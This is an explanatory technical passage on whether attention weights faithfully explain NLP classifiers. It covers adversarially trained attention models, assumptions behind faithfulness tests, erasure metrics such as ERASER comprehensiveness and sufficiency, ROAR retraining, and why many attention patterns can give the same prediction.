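### Training a whole model to attend differently

If a hand-written pattern is not a fair rival, a fair rival would be a complete model that predicts like the original and computes different attention for itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter set out to train one. Given a base model $\mathcal{M}_b$, they trained a second model $\mathcal{M}_a$ with the same architecture to minimise, for each text $i$,

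$$\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{M}_a, \mathcal{M}_b)^{(i)} = \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y_a^{(i)}, \hat y_b^{(i)}\big) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\alpha_a^{(i)} \,\|\, \alpha_b^{(i)}\big).$$

The total variation distance penalises the new model for predicting differently from the base model. The KL term, which is subtracted, rewards it for attending differently. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the KL term relative to the total variation distance. The loss doesn't include the correct labels, so the new model learns the task only by copying the base model's predictions.

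In the toy review, moving the attention weights from (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) gives a KL divergence of 0.53. With $\lambda$ = 0.0008, the reward is about 0.0004, so the move is worthwhile only if it shifts the prediction by less than that. Larger rewards come from putting weight on words to which the base model gave almost none. Moving all the weight to a word that had 0.001 gives a KL divergence of 6.9 and a reward of 0.0055. KL divergence makes a strong incentive because it has no upper limit, but Wiegreffe and Pinter report the results as Jensen-Shannon divergence.

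One set of parameters now has to work for every text, including test texts the model never saw in training. For each task, the table shows the adversarial model with the best F1 score among those whose attention diverged from the base model's by more than 0.4 on average. The "copying only" column gives the prediction difference for a model trained with $\lambda$ = 0, which is not rewarded for attending differently.

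| Task | F1, base model | F1, adversarial model | Mean prediction difference (TVD) | The same, copying only | Mean attention divergence (JSD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.008 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.405 |

Such models exist for all four tasks. On IMDB, the adversarial model classifies as well as the base model (0.906), with an attention divergence of 0.405. Its predictions differ from the base model's by 0.014 on average, while those of a model trained only to copy the base model's predictions differ by 0.011, so attending differently adds only about 0.003.

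Larger values of $\lambda$ push the attention further away. At a divergence of 0.691, where the two patterns have almost no overlap, the IMDB model still scores 0.888, better than the 0.879 of the model with uniform attention. On SST, raising $\lambda$ from 0.00052 to 0.000525 increased the divergence from 0.15 to 0.51, while the mean prediction difference stayed at 0.036. SST is also the task on which attention was stable across random seeds, so stable attention does not indicate that the predictions require it.

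For Diabetes, by contrast, the score falls to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646 and to 0.643 at the maximum, well below the 0.706 that uniform attention achieves. This fits Jain and Wallace's conjecture that a few telling words identify the diagnosis.

Wiegreffe and Pinter plot these results with attention divergence on the horizontal axis and prediction difference on the vertical axis. If the curve stays low and rises only late (a convex shape), attention is easy to manipulate, which supports the critics. If it rises early and then flattens (a concave shape), even a modest change in attention changes the prediction substantially. Most of the curves are convex. When they plot the classes separately, only the curve for the positive class of the diabetes task is close to concave.

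They do find that Jain and Wallace exaggerated how easy the manipulation is, since the hand-written patterns change the prediction much less than the trained models do for the same divergence in attention. In a review that begins "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", Jain and Wallace's method moves all the weight to one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary keeps weights above 0.1 on several words. Both still give the review a positive score above 0.998.

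### Lending the weights to a simpler model

In their most original test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether attention weights are useful outside the model that computed them. They built a small classifier that, like Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder, handles each word separately. For each text, in both training and testing, the classifier averages its word vectors using a fixed set of weights from elsewhere instead of computing its own attention.

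The reasoning is that if attention weights made sense only with the BiLSTM's mixed vectors, they would barely help a classifier that reads words one at a time. And if adversarial patterns were equally good explanations, they should help that classifier equally. The table gives F1 scores for four sources of weights.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
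| Learned by the small classifier itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights beat uniform weights on every task, and also beat the weights that the small classifier learns itself. On IMDB, the classifier scores 0.905 with the original weights, about the same as the full BiLSTM. This is good evidence that trained attention is not arbitrary.

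The adversarial weights do much worse on three of the four tasks. For this test, Wiegreffe and Pinter used the adversarial models trained with $\lambda$ = 0.001. The IMDB model diverges from the base model by 0.615. It scores 0.905 with its own weights, but the small classifier scores only 0.700 with them, far below its score with uniform weights. On SST the small classifier scores 0.592, which is lower than the 0.67 it would get by labeling every sentence positive. This is probably because the adversarial BiLSTM carries sentiment over to positions where the word itself expresses none, and the small classifier receives the weights on those positions without the sentiment.

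Wiegreffe and Pinter describe adversarial weights as usually "completely incapable" of providing useful guides. That is too strong for diabetes, where adversarial weights score 0.503 and uniform weights 0.404. On anemia, adversarial weights match the original ones (0.932 against 0.931). Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the anemia result to the data, which lean towards positive cases with a handful of telling words. An adversary can't easily avoid those words, so its attention stays closer to the original, with a divergence of about 0.58 compared with more than 0.61 on the other tasks. That gap seems small for such a large difference in outcome, though an average divergence may not show which words kept their weight.

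### Whether the guide test shows what the model used

The test shows that the original weights carry information about the label that helps a classifier that processes each word separately, but it doesn't show that the BiLSTM based its prediction on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe the result as a measure of token importance "which is not model-dependent", and their slides recommend using guides "to judge token-output correlation". Faithfulness concerns one particular model, and a measure that doesn't depend on the model can correctly identify which words are associated with the label even if the model didn't rely on them.

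This could happen through a leak. The BiLSTM reads the whole review before it computes any weights, so the weights can reflect its prediction. For example, a BiLSTM could put its weight on "the" if the review is positive and on "a" if it is negative. The small classifier would learn that a high weight on "the" means positive, and would score very well. The heat map would then pass the test even though the words it shaded were clearly not the reason for the prediction. Real attention is surely not this extreme, but a milder leak could account for part of the advantage over weights that the small classifier learns for itself. None of the four sources of weights controls for it. Replacing the words with meaningless labels, or predicting the BiLSTM's output from the weights alone, would give some idea of the size of the leak.

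An accurate heat map can also fail the test. Suppose a badly trained classifier relies on the word "popcorn", which happened to occur in many positive training reviews but doesn't help classify new ones. A faithful heat map would shade "popcorn", and it would do badly as a guide because it correctly describes a bad model.

A similar problem affects the comparison with the adversarial models. Their weights are poor guides to which words are informative, but each adversarial model used its own weights to compute its predictions. So the test separates heat maps that point to informative words from heat maps that don't. This helps someone who wants to find the relevant passage in a document, as Jain originally did, and it counters the suggestion that any pattern with the same prediction is an equally good explanation. But it doesn't establish whether the original heat map describes the original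 model faithfully.

### What the adversarial models concede

Wiegreffe and Pinter designed the trained adversary as a fairer version of Jain and Wallace's experiment, but its results still largely favored the critics. They acknowledge that the convex curves support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, and that the results should give pause to researchers who look to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation".

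The concession is larger than it may appear. The best objection to Jain and Wallace was that no trained model might ever produce their alternative attention patterns. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models that attend very differently from the original, apply one scoring function to every text, and classify unseen texts about as well. Critics can still argue that the patterns can plausibly diverge only so far, and that the objection holds for tasks such as diabetes, where a few words decide the classification. But they can no longer dismiss non-unique attention as an artefact of setting the weights by hand.

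The adversarial models do not refute the original heat maps. Training changed the encoder and the output layer as well as the scoring function, so an adversarial model may process the text differently from the base model. The adversarial models show that the task and the architecture allow different attention, but they don't show that the base model's own attention made no difference.

By 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe were presenting the adversarial curves together and offering a second reading, in which even a curve that rises quickly may not support attention as a faithful explanation, because its differences in prediction are small in absolute terms and random seeds alone cause a lot of variation. The point about small differences needs some care in the diabetes task, where the mean prediction difference at the maximum divergence is only 0.069, but four fifths of the test summaries are negative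 and the F1 score for detecting diabetes has dropped by 0.13.

The defenders of attention-based explanations drew a modest conclusion from the start. Summarizing the work in AIhub's *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), Wiegreffe and Pinter caution "against a one-size-fits-all stance" and encourage researchers to run the tests on their own task. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still found no definitive theoretical support for either side, since both had relied mainly on experiments.

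Jain and Wiegreffe now agree that attention in LSTM models can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, and that researchers must evaluate faithfulness and plausibility separately. They also warn against careless analogies between machines and human behaviour, a warning that is in some tension with Pinter's post, which appeals to how people justify themselves. They later collaborated on a classifier that selects its explanation by applying a threshold to attention before it makes a prediction.

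## How faithfulness is defined and measured

Both sides of the 2019 debate wanted to know whether attention is faithful, but they ran different experiments and judged them by different standards. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg instead asked what a researcher must already assume about a model before such an experiment can count against an explanation. They found three assumptions in the literature, mostly unstated, and described them without endorsing them.

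### Three assumptions behind the tests

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If that is true, a method of explanation is unfaithful when it explains two models differently although they make the same decisions. Let $E(M, x)$ be the explanation that the method gives for model $M$ on input $x$. The demand is then

$$M(x) = M'(x) \text{ for all } x \;\Rightarrow\; E(M, x) = E(M', x).$$

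Jacovi and Goldberg also conclude that an explanation that can make decisions itself, such as a decision tree trained to imitate a network, is unfaithful to the extent that its decisions differ from the network's. A heat map makes no decisions, so one proposal they cite is to show people the text and the explanation and ask them to guess what the model decided.

The *prediction assumption* concerns a single model. On similar inputs, it makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is then unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs:

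$$x \approx x' \text{ and } M(x) \approx M(x') \;\Rightarrow\; E(M, x) \approx E(M, x').$$

The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Heat maps rely on this assumption because a single number can sum up a word's role only if that role doesn't depend on the surrounding words. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude only that heat maps can be faithful under certain circumstances.

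The model and prediction assumptions both lead to versions of the invariance requirement, because under both, matching predictions must have matching explanations. The experimenter changes the model under the model assumption and the input under the prediction assumption. Under the invariance requirement itself, the experimenter changes only the attention pattern and keeps the text and most of the model fixed.

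Jacovi and Goldberg place Jain and Wallace's adversarial patterns under the prediction assumption, because these are different explanations of one decision about one text. The fit is loose, because the method being tested reads off the weights that the model computed, which gives exactly one pattern for any one text. A pattern inserted by hand violates the assumption only if it also counts as an explanation that the method gives, and the two sides disagree about whether it does. Jain and Wallace's correlation experiment rests on the linearity assumption instead, because it compares two numbers for each word.

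Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversaries fall mainly under the model assumption, which says that models making the same predictions reason in the same way. The adversaries predict almost the same as the base model but attend differently, so anyone who accepts this assumption must call attention unfaithful on those tasks.

Two computer programs can produce the same results by different methods. One can sort a list by swapping neighbours and another by splitting the list and merging the parts, so faithful explanations of the two must differ. The prediction assumption has similar exceptions. A lender's program might reject an applicant of 17 because she is a minor, and reject her again at 18 because she has no income. The inputs and outputs are nearly identical, but the correct explanations are different. The linearity assumption fails on "not bad" in a film review, where "bad" counts in the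 film's favour only because of "not".

A failure of invariance is evidence of unfaithfulness only to the extent that the relevant assumption holds for the model. Jacovi and Goldberg left evaluating the assumptions to later work.

### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg's main complaint is that researchers usually looked for one case in which an assumption fails for some method, then declared the method unfaithful. They expect this to succeed against every method, and they call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". An explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information, and by the pigeonhole principle (with more pigeons than holes, some hole must hold at least two) the explanation and the reasoning will diverge on some inputs.

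The argument is right that heat maps lose information, but this doesn't quite prove that strict faithfulness is impossible. If there are fewer possible heat maps than possible computations, some different computations must share a heat map. That makes the heat map incomplete, but an incomplete account can still be accurate in everything it includes, as a street map without footpaths is. The lost information rules out strict faithfulness only if a faithful explanation has to convey the whole process. The distinction between incomplete and inaccurate is only a limited defense of heat maps, however, because pale shading implies that a word mattered little, which can be false.

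Jacovi and Goldberg propose grading faithfulness in two ways. One is by model and task, since a method might be faithful enough for, say, film reviews but not for question answering. The other is by input, so that a user could trust the explanation of a particular decision even though the method fails on other inputs. Jain and Wallace's earlier results were uneven in this way, since invariance nearly held for patients predicted to have diabetes but failed for long film reviews.

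A graded criterion needs a scale and a threshold. Jacovi and Goldberg supply neither and present the task as a challenge to the field. The scale matters most here because it determines whether an explanation must be unique to get the top grade. If the scale measures how far attention can move before the prediction changes, a unique pattern gets the top grade, which makes the scale a graded version of the invariance requirement. If it measures how well the weights predict the effect of deleting words, uniqueness is irrelevant. Replacing a yes-or-no verdict with grades doesn't settle which scale is right. The threshold probably has to vary with the use. A heat map that misleads on one text in five is acceptable for a developer looking for a bug but not for a judge deciding on bail.

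Jacovi and Goldberg do rule out some measures of faithfulness. One is human judgement of the explanations, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. Another is how well users perform when shown the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose heat maps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking heat maps and make better decisions, even though the highlighting never reflects the model's computation.

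They also exclude measures that depend on the correct labels, because a faithful method must explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. This counts against using Wiegreffe and Pinter's guide test to measure faithfulness, since the test scores the borrowed weights by how well the small classifier matches the true labels.

### Erasing the important words

Most working measures start from linearity. The experimenter erases the words that the explanation ranks highest and observes how the prediction changes. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) turned this test into two scores. Jain and Wallace both co-wrote the paper, yet its faithfulness measures involve no alternative attention patterns. ERASER also contains passages that people marked as evidence for the right answer, but it scores agreement with those passages separately, as a measure of plausibility.

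Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class $j$ on the full text $x$, and let $r$ be the set of words that the explanation selects. The scores are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j,$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the selected words. Suppose a classifier is 0.95 confident that a review is positive. Without the top words its confidence falls to 0.40, so comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. With only the top words it is 0.90 confident, so sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, *low* sufficiency. This one does well on both.

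A heat map scores every word and selects none, so somebody has to choose a cutoff. DeYoung and colleagues take as many top words as people marked on average in that dataset. Alternatively, they average over several cutoffs, erasing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|+1} \sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal{B}|} \big( m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j \big).$$

Here $|\mathcal{B}|$ is the number of cutoffs (five), $r_k$ contains the words up to the $k$-th cutoff, and $r_0$ is empty. If confidence drops by 0.05, 0.20, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.65 at the five cutoffs, the score is 1.80 / 6 = 0.30.

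Faithfulness scores mean little without a baseline, so DeYoung and colleagues also report scores for randomly ordered words. On ERASER's film reviews, the highest average comprehensiveness was 0.187, for LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's predictions on altered copies of the text. Randomly ordered words scored 0.058. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the highest score was 0.028, again for LIME. This makes it hard to set a threshold for graded faithfulness, because one low enough for LIME to pass on BoolQ would also let randomly ordered words pass on the film reviews. DeYoung and colleagues regard the best way to measure faithfulness as an open question.

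Neither score requires an explanation to be unique. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "wonderful", and the classifier is 0.95 confident with both words, 0.90 with either one alone, and 0.50 with neither. The explanations "superb" and "wonderful" then tie, each with a sufficiency of 0.05 and a comprehensiveness of 0.05. Naming both words raises comprehensiveness to 0.45. Each word alone scores low on comprehensiveness because it leaves out part of the evidence, so the low score doesn't mean that the model ignored "superb". The model recomputes its attention each time words are removed, so the scores are relevant to the input-sensitivity requirement and not to the invariance requirement.

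Serrano and Smith used a related measure in 2019 that needs no cutoff. They counted how much of the input has to go, in order of importance, before the decision flips. For a text of $n$ words this share is

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{n} \min \{ k : \text{removing the top } k \text{ words changes the decision on } x \}.$$

If removing the top three words of a 20-word review changes the prediction from positive to negative, the share of words removed is 0.15. Another ranking of the same words that needs twelve removals has a share of 0.60 and is worse. With only two classes, the decision in the example with 0.95 and 0.40 has flipped by the time the top words are gone.

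The share measures only when the prediction flips. A prediction at 0.51 will flip under almost any ranking, and a model that predicts "negative" for an empty text may never flip on some negative reviews. The result also depends on what the experimenter erases. Setting a word's attention weight to zero and rescaling the others leaves the hidden vectors unchanged, so the word's content can remain in its neighbours' vectors. Deleting the word itself removes that content too.

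### Agreement with another attribution method

Jain and Wallace avoid the cutoff differently, by correlating the whole ranking with another method's. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) examined whether any method should be the standard in such a comparison. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and a BiLSTM like Jain and Wallace's on two film-review tasks and three sentence-pair tasks. In each of three training runs, they ranked the words in 500 test texts per task by attention and by five attribution methods.

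The five methods were LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along the path from a blank input to the real one. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations for the real input with those for a blank input. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate a word's SHAP value; Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients, and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT. The table gives the range of the mean Kendall's $\tau$ over the five tasks.

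| Methods compared | DistilBERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.39–0.55 | 0.65–0.97 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.45–0.60 | 0.58–0.87 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04–0.18 | 0.22–0.81 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.11–0.29 | 0.21–0.65 |

On DistilBERT, two explanation methods agree moderately if one builds on the other and hardly at all otherwise. Even the two approximations of the same SHAP value correlate at 0.18 at most, so we can learn very little about attention from its failure to match either of them.

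This objection has less force against Jain and Wallace, who used BiLSTMs. On the two film-review tasks, attention is the outlier on the BiLSTM. The other five methods correlate with each other at 0.44 to 0.97, but with attention at only 0.11 to 0.25. LIME is among the methods that agree and uses no gradients, so a shared reliance on gradients can't fully explain the agreement. The five could still share an error, and Neely and colleagues are right that without a known correct answer, a rank correlation shows only how similar two rankings are.

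The rank correlation $\tau$ may not measure agreement between explanations very well. Neely and colleagues give the example "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial". The heat maps look rather similar, and almost all of them highlight "technically", but the average $\tau$ between the methods is 0.01. Comparing only the top few words might help, but Neely and colleagues point out that it is hard to choose how many, and that earlier attempts had mixed results.

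Neely and colleagues' last objection is that using agreement to test faithfulness assumes there is one ideal ranking for every method to recover. They doubt this. If two words in a pair of sentences contradict each other, neither is obviously more important, and several rankings may be both faithful and plausible. The correlation test therefore depends on its own assumption of uniqueness, even though it involves no alternative attention patterns.

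As a replacement, they suggest trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations match human intuition for the intended use. This tests plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against substituting for faithfulness. Their plan for future work is better: they would use artificial data with a single correct ranking. Even then, the experimenter would have to check that the trained model relies on the inputs that determine the label.

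### Inputs unlike the training data

Erasure measures how the model's prediction changes when words are removed, so it doesn't need another attribution method as a standard. Its weakness is that a review with half its words missing is unlike anything the model saw in training. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker and colleagues (2018) objected that a fall in performance might then come from the unfamiliar input rather than the lost information.

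Their remedy is to remove and retrain, or ROAR:

1. Rank the parts of every input by estimated importance.
2. Remove the top share $t$ of them from every training and test example.
3. Train a new model $M_t$ on the reduced data, five times for each method and each value of $t$.
4. Record the loss of accuracy, $\mathrm{acc}(M) - \mathrm{acc}(M_t)$.

ROAR trains the new model only on reduced inputs, so they are familiar to it, and a large drop in accuracy indicates a good ranking. In a test on artificial data, accuracy under ROAR stayed level until 75% of the features had been removed and removal reached the informative ones.

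If accuracy doesn't fall, the result is harder to interpret. Hooker and colleagues note that when several inputs are completely redundant, accuracy might not fall until all of them are removed. A film review that gives its verdict in three places poses this problem, as it does for comprehensiveness. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) identifies another fault, that the retrained model can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in the scores, so they partly depend on how blurred an attribution map is.

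*GANMEX* (2020) points out the fault in ROAR that is most serious for the dispute about attention. ROAR scores a series of retrained models, so it indicates which features matter in the dataset more than which features a particular model used. For example, if a badly trained classifier relies on "popcorn", a heat map that faithfully shades that word gets a poor score, because a new model trained without the word does just as well.

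Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, dispute the original objection as stated. They argue that for one fixed model, the cause of the drop in confidence is clear, because the experimenter replaced some words and the prediction changed. In their view, asking what the model would have done if it had been trained on such inputs means asking about a different model.

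They think erasure is also a problem because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on other things, such as the random numbers that training started from. Suppose a model is trained to classify single words, and the experimenter erases a word by replacing it with a special mask token. Every erasure then produces the same input, a lone mask, which never appeared in training. If one training run gives the mask a 0.70 chance of being positive and another gives it 0.20, then "superb", at 0.95 in both runs, has a comprehensiveness of 0.25 in one and 0.75 in the other, even though both runs learned the same thing about the word.

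Hase and colleagues call such explanations *socially misaligned*, meaning that they convey a different kind of information from what people expect. Jacovi and Goldberg had introduced the term for classifiers that select some words and then predict from those words alone. DeYoung and colleagues treat these classifiers as faithful by construction, but the selected words are not the reason for the answer if the part that selects them has already determined the answer and picks words that signal it.

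Hase and colleagues propose *counterfactual training* as a remedy. For every training text, they add a copy that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words and has the same label. This lowers accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but raises it by up to 22.9 points on texts with erased words.

Counterfactual training also changes the scores a good deal. Hase and colleagues tried random selections of words and kept the best one. On SNLI, the sufficiency of these selections was −0.02 for ordinary models and 0.15 for models with counterfactual training. The negative value means that ordinary models were more confident with most of the text missing than with all of it. On BoolQ, counterfactual training lowered comprehensiveness from 0.56 to 0.32. Much of an ordinary model's score on these measures can therefore be an effect of unfamiliar inputs.

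How words are erased also matters. When BERT classified single sentences from film reviews, replacing words with a vector of zeros lowered its accuracy by up to 10 points more than replacing the same words with the mask token. In tests by Hase and colleagues, counterfactual training almost removed such differences. For models without this training, they recommend using the mask token or blocking attention to the erased words.

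Random search, limited to about a thousand runs of the model, found selections of words with better sufficiency than LIME's in nine of ten comparisons. If random sampling finds such selections so easily, many different sets of words are probably enough for the same prediction.

Only someone who trains the model can use counterfactual training, so it can't help with the heat map of a classifier that is already in use. The argument for it also depends on what people want to know. Someone who asks what the model has learned about "superb" should discount its arbitrary reaction to a mask, but that reaction matters to someone who asks how this particular model will behave on damaged text.

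### Predicting the effect of an intervention

A definition from August 2026 builds this remedy into the meaning of faithfulness. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an attribution faithful relative to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$. An intervention might be replacing a word with a mask. The definition has two conditions:

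- *Agreement*: the attribution predicts the effect of every intervention in the family to within $\xi$. If $\Delta\ell$ is the observed change in the logit (the raw score for an output, before the softmax) and $\hat\Delta\ell$ is the change that the attribution implies, then $|\Delta\ell - \hat\Delta\ell| \le \xi$.
- *Validity*: the model's training covered the altered states that the interventions produce.

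The toy review "superb funny film" illustrates agreement. Its logit is 2.6, to which "superb" contributes 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, "funny" 0.2 and "film" nothing. Used as an attribution, these contributions imply that the logit falls by 2.4, 0.2 and 0 when the filler replaces each word in turn. The logit actually falls by 2.2 for "superb" and 0.2 for "funny", but rises by 0.65 for "film", because the other words take over most of the weight that "film" had. The attribution is therefore faithful with a tolerance of 0.7 but not with one of 0.25, which the error of 0.65 for "film" exceeds. A raw heat map of attention weights can't be tested this way without a rule that converts each weight into a change in the logit.

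Validity addresses the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Madsen and colleagues built Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that learns by filling in masked words. Because it sees masks throughout training, it learns to treat a mask as missing information, much as in counterfactual training but from the start. Agreement compares a prediction with an experiment, not one attribution method with another, so it avoids the fault that Neely and colleagues found.

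It is less clear how well the model meets the definition for input words. Madsen and colleagues attribute outputs to input words with Integrated Gradients, which takes gradients along a path from the mask to the word, including at blends of the two. Training covers only the ends of that path, since a word is either masked or not, although they describe the path as consisting of states the model was trained on. The four interpretability metrics they track as their models grow all concern the model's internal concepts, and none measures $|\Delta\ell - \hat\Delta\ell|$ for input words. The definition supplies the scale that Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal lacked and includes a threshold, $\xi$, but doesn't set its value.

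Any number of attributions can be faithful explanations for the same model and output. If two attributions each come within $\xi$ of the observed change for every intervention in the family, their predictions differ by at most $2\xi$. They must therefore nearly agree on the effects of those interventions, but they may disagree about anything else. With another family of interventions, a quite different attribution might be the faithful one.

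The definition also applies to one model at a time, so it drops the model assumption. Madsen and colleagues still regard multiplicity as a problem, because models with the same accuracy can give contradictory attributions for the same input. They think this can make even a faithful explanation arbitrary, since it depends on which model training happened to produce. They therefore fix the list of concepts, the mask and the additive structure in advance for all training runs, while the learned parameters still vary. In this scheme, faithfulness and uniqueness are separate goals, and a method can achieve faithfulness without uniqueness.

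Under this definition, neither of the main 2019 experiments could show that attention is unfaithful. Jain and Wallace's shuffled and adversarial patterns are interventions, but they fail the validity condition because the model was trained only with weights produced by its own scoring function. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries are different models, not interventions on the original one. To establish that attention is faithful, someone would still have to show that the weights predict the effect of valid interventions.

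## Why many attention patterns can give the same prediction

Jain and Wallace searched for alternative attention patterns and found them, but their search did not explain why such patterns exist. The causes lie in the arithmetic of weighted averages, the encoder, the output layer and the task. Distinguishing these causes matters because a fault in one encoder is a reason to change the encoder, not to give up on attention.

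### A three-word example

Suppose an attention layer takes a weighted average of three words' vectors, and each vector is a single number: 1, 0 and −1. The weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) give 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The weights (0.3, 0.7, 0) and (0.65, 0, 0.35) also give 0.3, although the middle word has most of the weight in the first of these patterns and none in the second. The rest of the model receives only 0.3, so it makes the same prediction in all three cases.

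We can find every alternative with a little algebra. Let $(c_1, c_2, c_3)$ be the change in the weights. The average stays the same if $c_1 - c_3 = 0$, and the weights still sum to one if $c_1 + c_2 + c_3 = 0$. The change must therefore be a multiple of (1, −2, 1). This moves weight from the middle word equally to its two neighbours, or the reverse, and the neighbours' effects on the average cancel. Starting from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the multiple can range from −0.2, where the third weight reaches zero, to 0.15, where the second does. These limits give the two alternatives above.

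A peaked pattern such as (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) can change very little without changing the prediction. Its alternatives range only from (0.97, 0.03, 0) to (0.985, 0, 0.015), and all of them put nearly all the attention on the first word.

But a peak limits the alternatives only if it falls on a word that the others can't replace. The first word has the highest value of the three, so no mixture of the others can replace it. The pattern (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) is just as peaked, but it can change to (0.5, 0, 0.5) without changing the prediction, because the middle word's value is exactly halfway between its neighbours' values. In a long text, a mixture of other words can often replace the dominant one, which may be part of the reason Jain and Wallace found very different patterns almost as easily when one word dominated.

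### More words than dimensions

A real head averages vectors with many coordinates, and each coordinate adds an equation that an alternative pattern must satisfy. Brunner and colleagues counted these equations for transformers. They call a head's attention weights *identifiable* for an input if the head's output determines them uniquely.

Let $a$ be the attention pattern for one position in a text of $d_s$ tokens, and let $T$ be the matrix whose rows are the value vectors the head averages, so that its output is $aT$. A change $c$ in the weights leaves the output the same if $cT = 0$. The value vectors have only $d_v$ coordinates, so the rank of $T$ is at most $d_v$, and the space of changes that leave the output the same has dimension at least $d_s - d_v$. Requiring the weights to still sum to one removes at most one dimension. With 512 tokens and BERT's head dimension of 64, the space has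 at least 448 dimensions, or 447 if the weights must sum to one. For the three-word example, the same count gives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1.

The weights must also stay non-negative. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions is always possible. The longest possible step in direction $c$ is

$$\lambda_{\max} = \min_{i:\, c_i < 0} \frac{a_i}{-c_i},$$

which for (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the direction (1, −2, 1) is 0.3 / 2 = 0.15.

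Brunner and colleagues correctly conclude that infinitely many sets of attention weights give the same output, but those sets can be very similar. For example, there are infinitely many patterns between (0.97, 0.03, 0) and (0.985, 0, 0.015), and their heat maps would look alike. Brunner and colleagues note that a near-zero weight can tightly limit how far the weights can move in a given direction. Their theorem shows that alternatives exist, but how different they are depends on the particular input's vectors and weights.

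Identifiability in Brunner's sense also concerns the head's output, not the prediction. Equal outputs give equal predictions, but different outputs can give the same prediction too. Jain and Wallace's review classifiers reduce the averaged vector to one number before they predict, so the attention weights on a 179-word review can change in at least 177 independent directions without changing the prediction at all, however long the hidden vectors are. For a 19-word sentence from SST, a network with a few hundred numbers in each hidden vector would normally have identifiable weights, because the averaged vector would determine them, but the prediction still wouldn't be enough to determine them.

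This source of non-uniqueness is therefore a problem for attention in general, but only because it affects any weighted average with more terms than equations. Its severity depends on the design. A wider head can make the weights identifiable from its output for longer texts, but 179 weights can't be recovered from a single probability, however wide the head is.

In statistics, identifiability has an older meaning that applies to a model's parameters. Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2025), in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, study it for attention networks without normalisation, and *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) argues that some query and key parameters can have no meaningful effect. Such results need not affect how someone reads an attention heat map, because different parameters can produce the same attention weights. For example, doubling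 every query and halving every key changes the parameters but does not change any attention weight.

### What queries and keys can produce

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that Brunner's proof covers only half of the head. The proof takes the vectors $T$ as given and shows which weights would produce the same average. But a transformer has to compute its weights from queries and keys, which limits the weights it can produce.

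The size of the key vectors, $d_k$, which is usually 64, limits the attention patterns a head can produce. The scores for a whole text form a square table with one row per query position. Each score is a dot product of two vectors of length $d_k$, so the table has rank at most $d_k$. The head can produce an alternative set of patterns for all positions only if applying the softmax to some table of rank at most $d_k$ gives those patterns.

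Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this with a small sentiment classifier and IMDB reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they constructed 1,000 alternatives that satisfied all of Brunner's conditions, then calculated the score table each would need. Every table had full rank, above the limit of 64, so queries and keys of that size could not have produced any of the alternatives.

The test samples tables of random numbers, which almost always have full rank, so it would miss the low-rank alternatives even if there were infinitely many of them.

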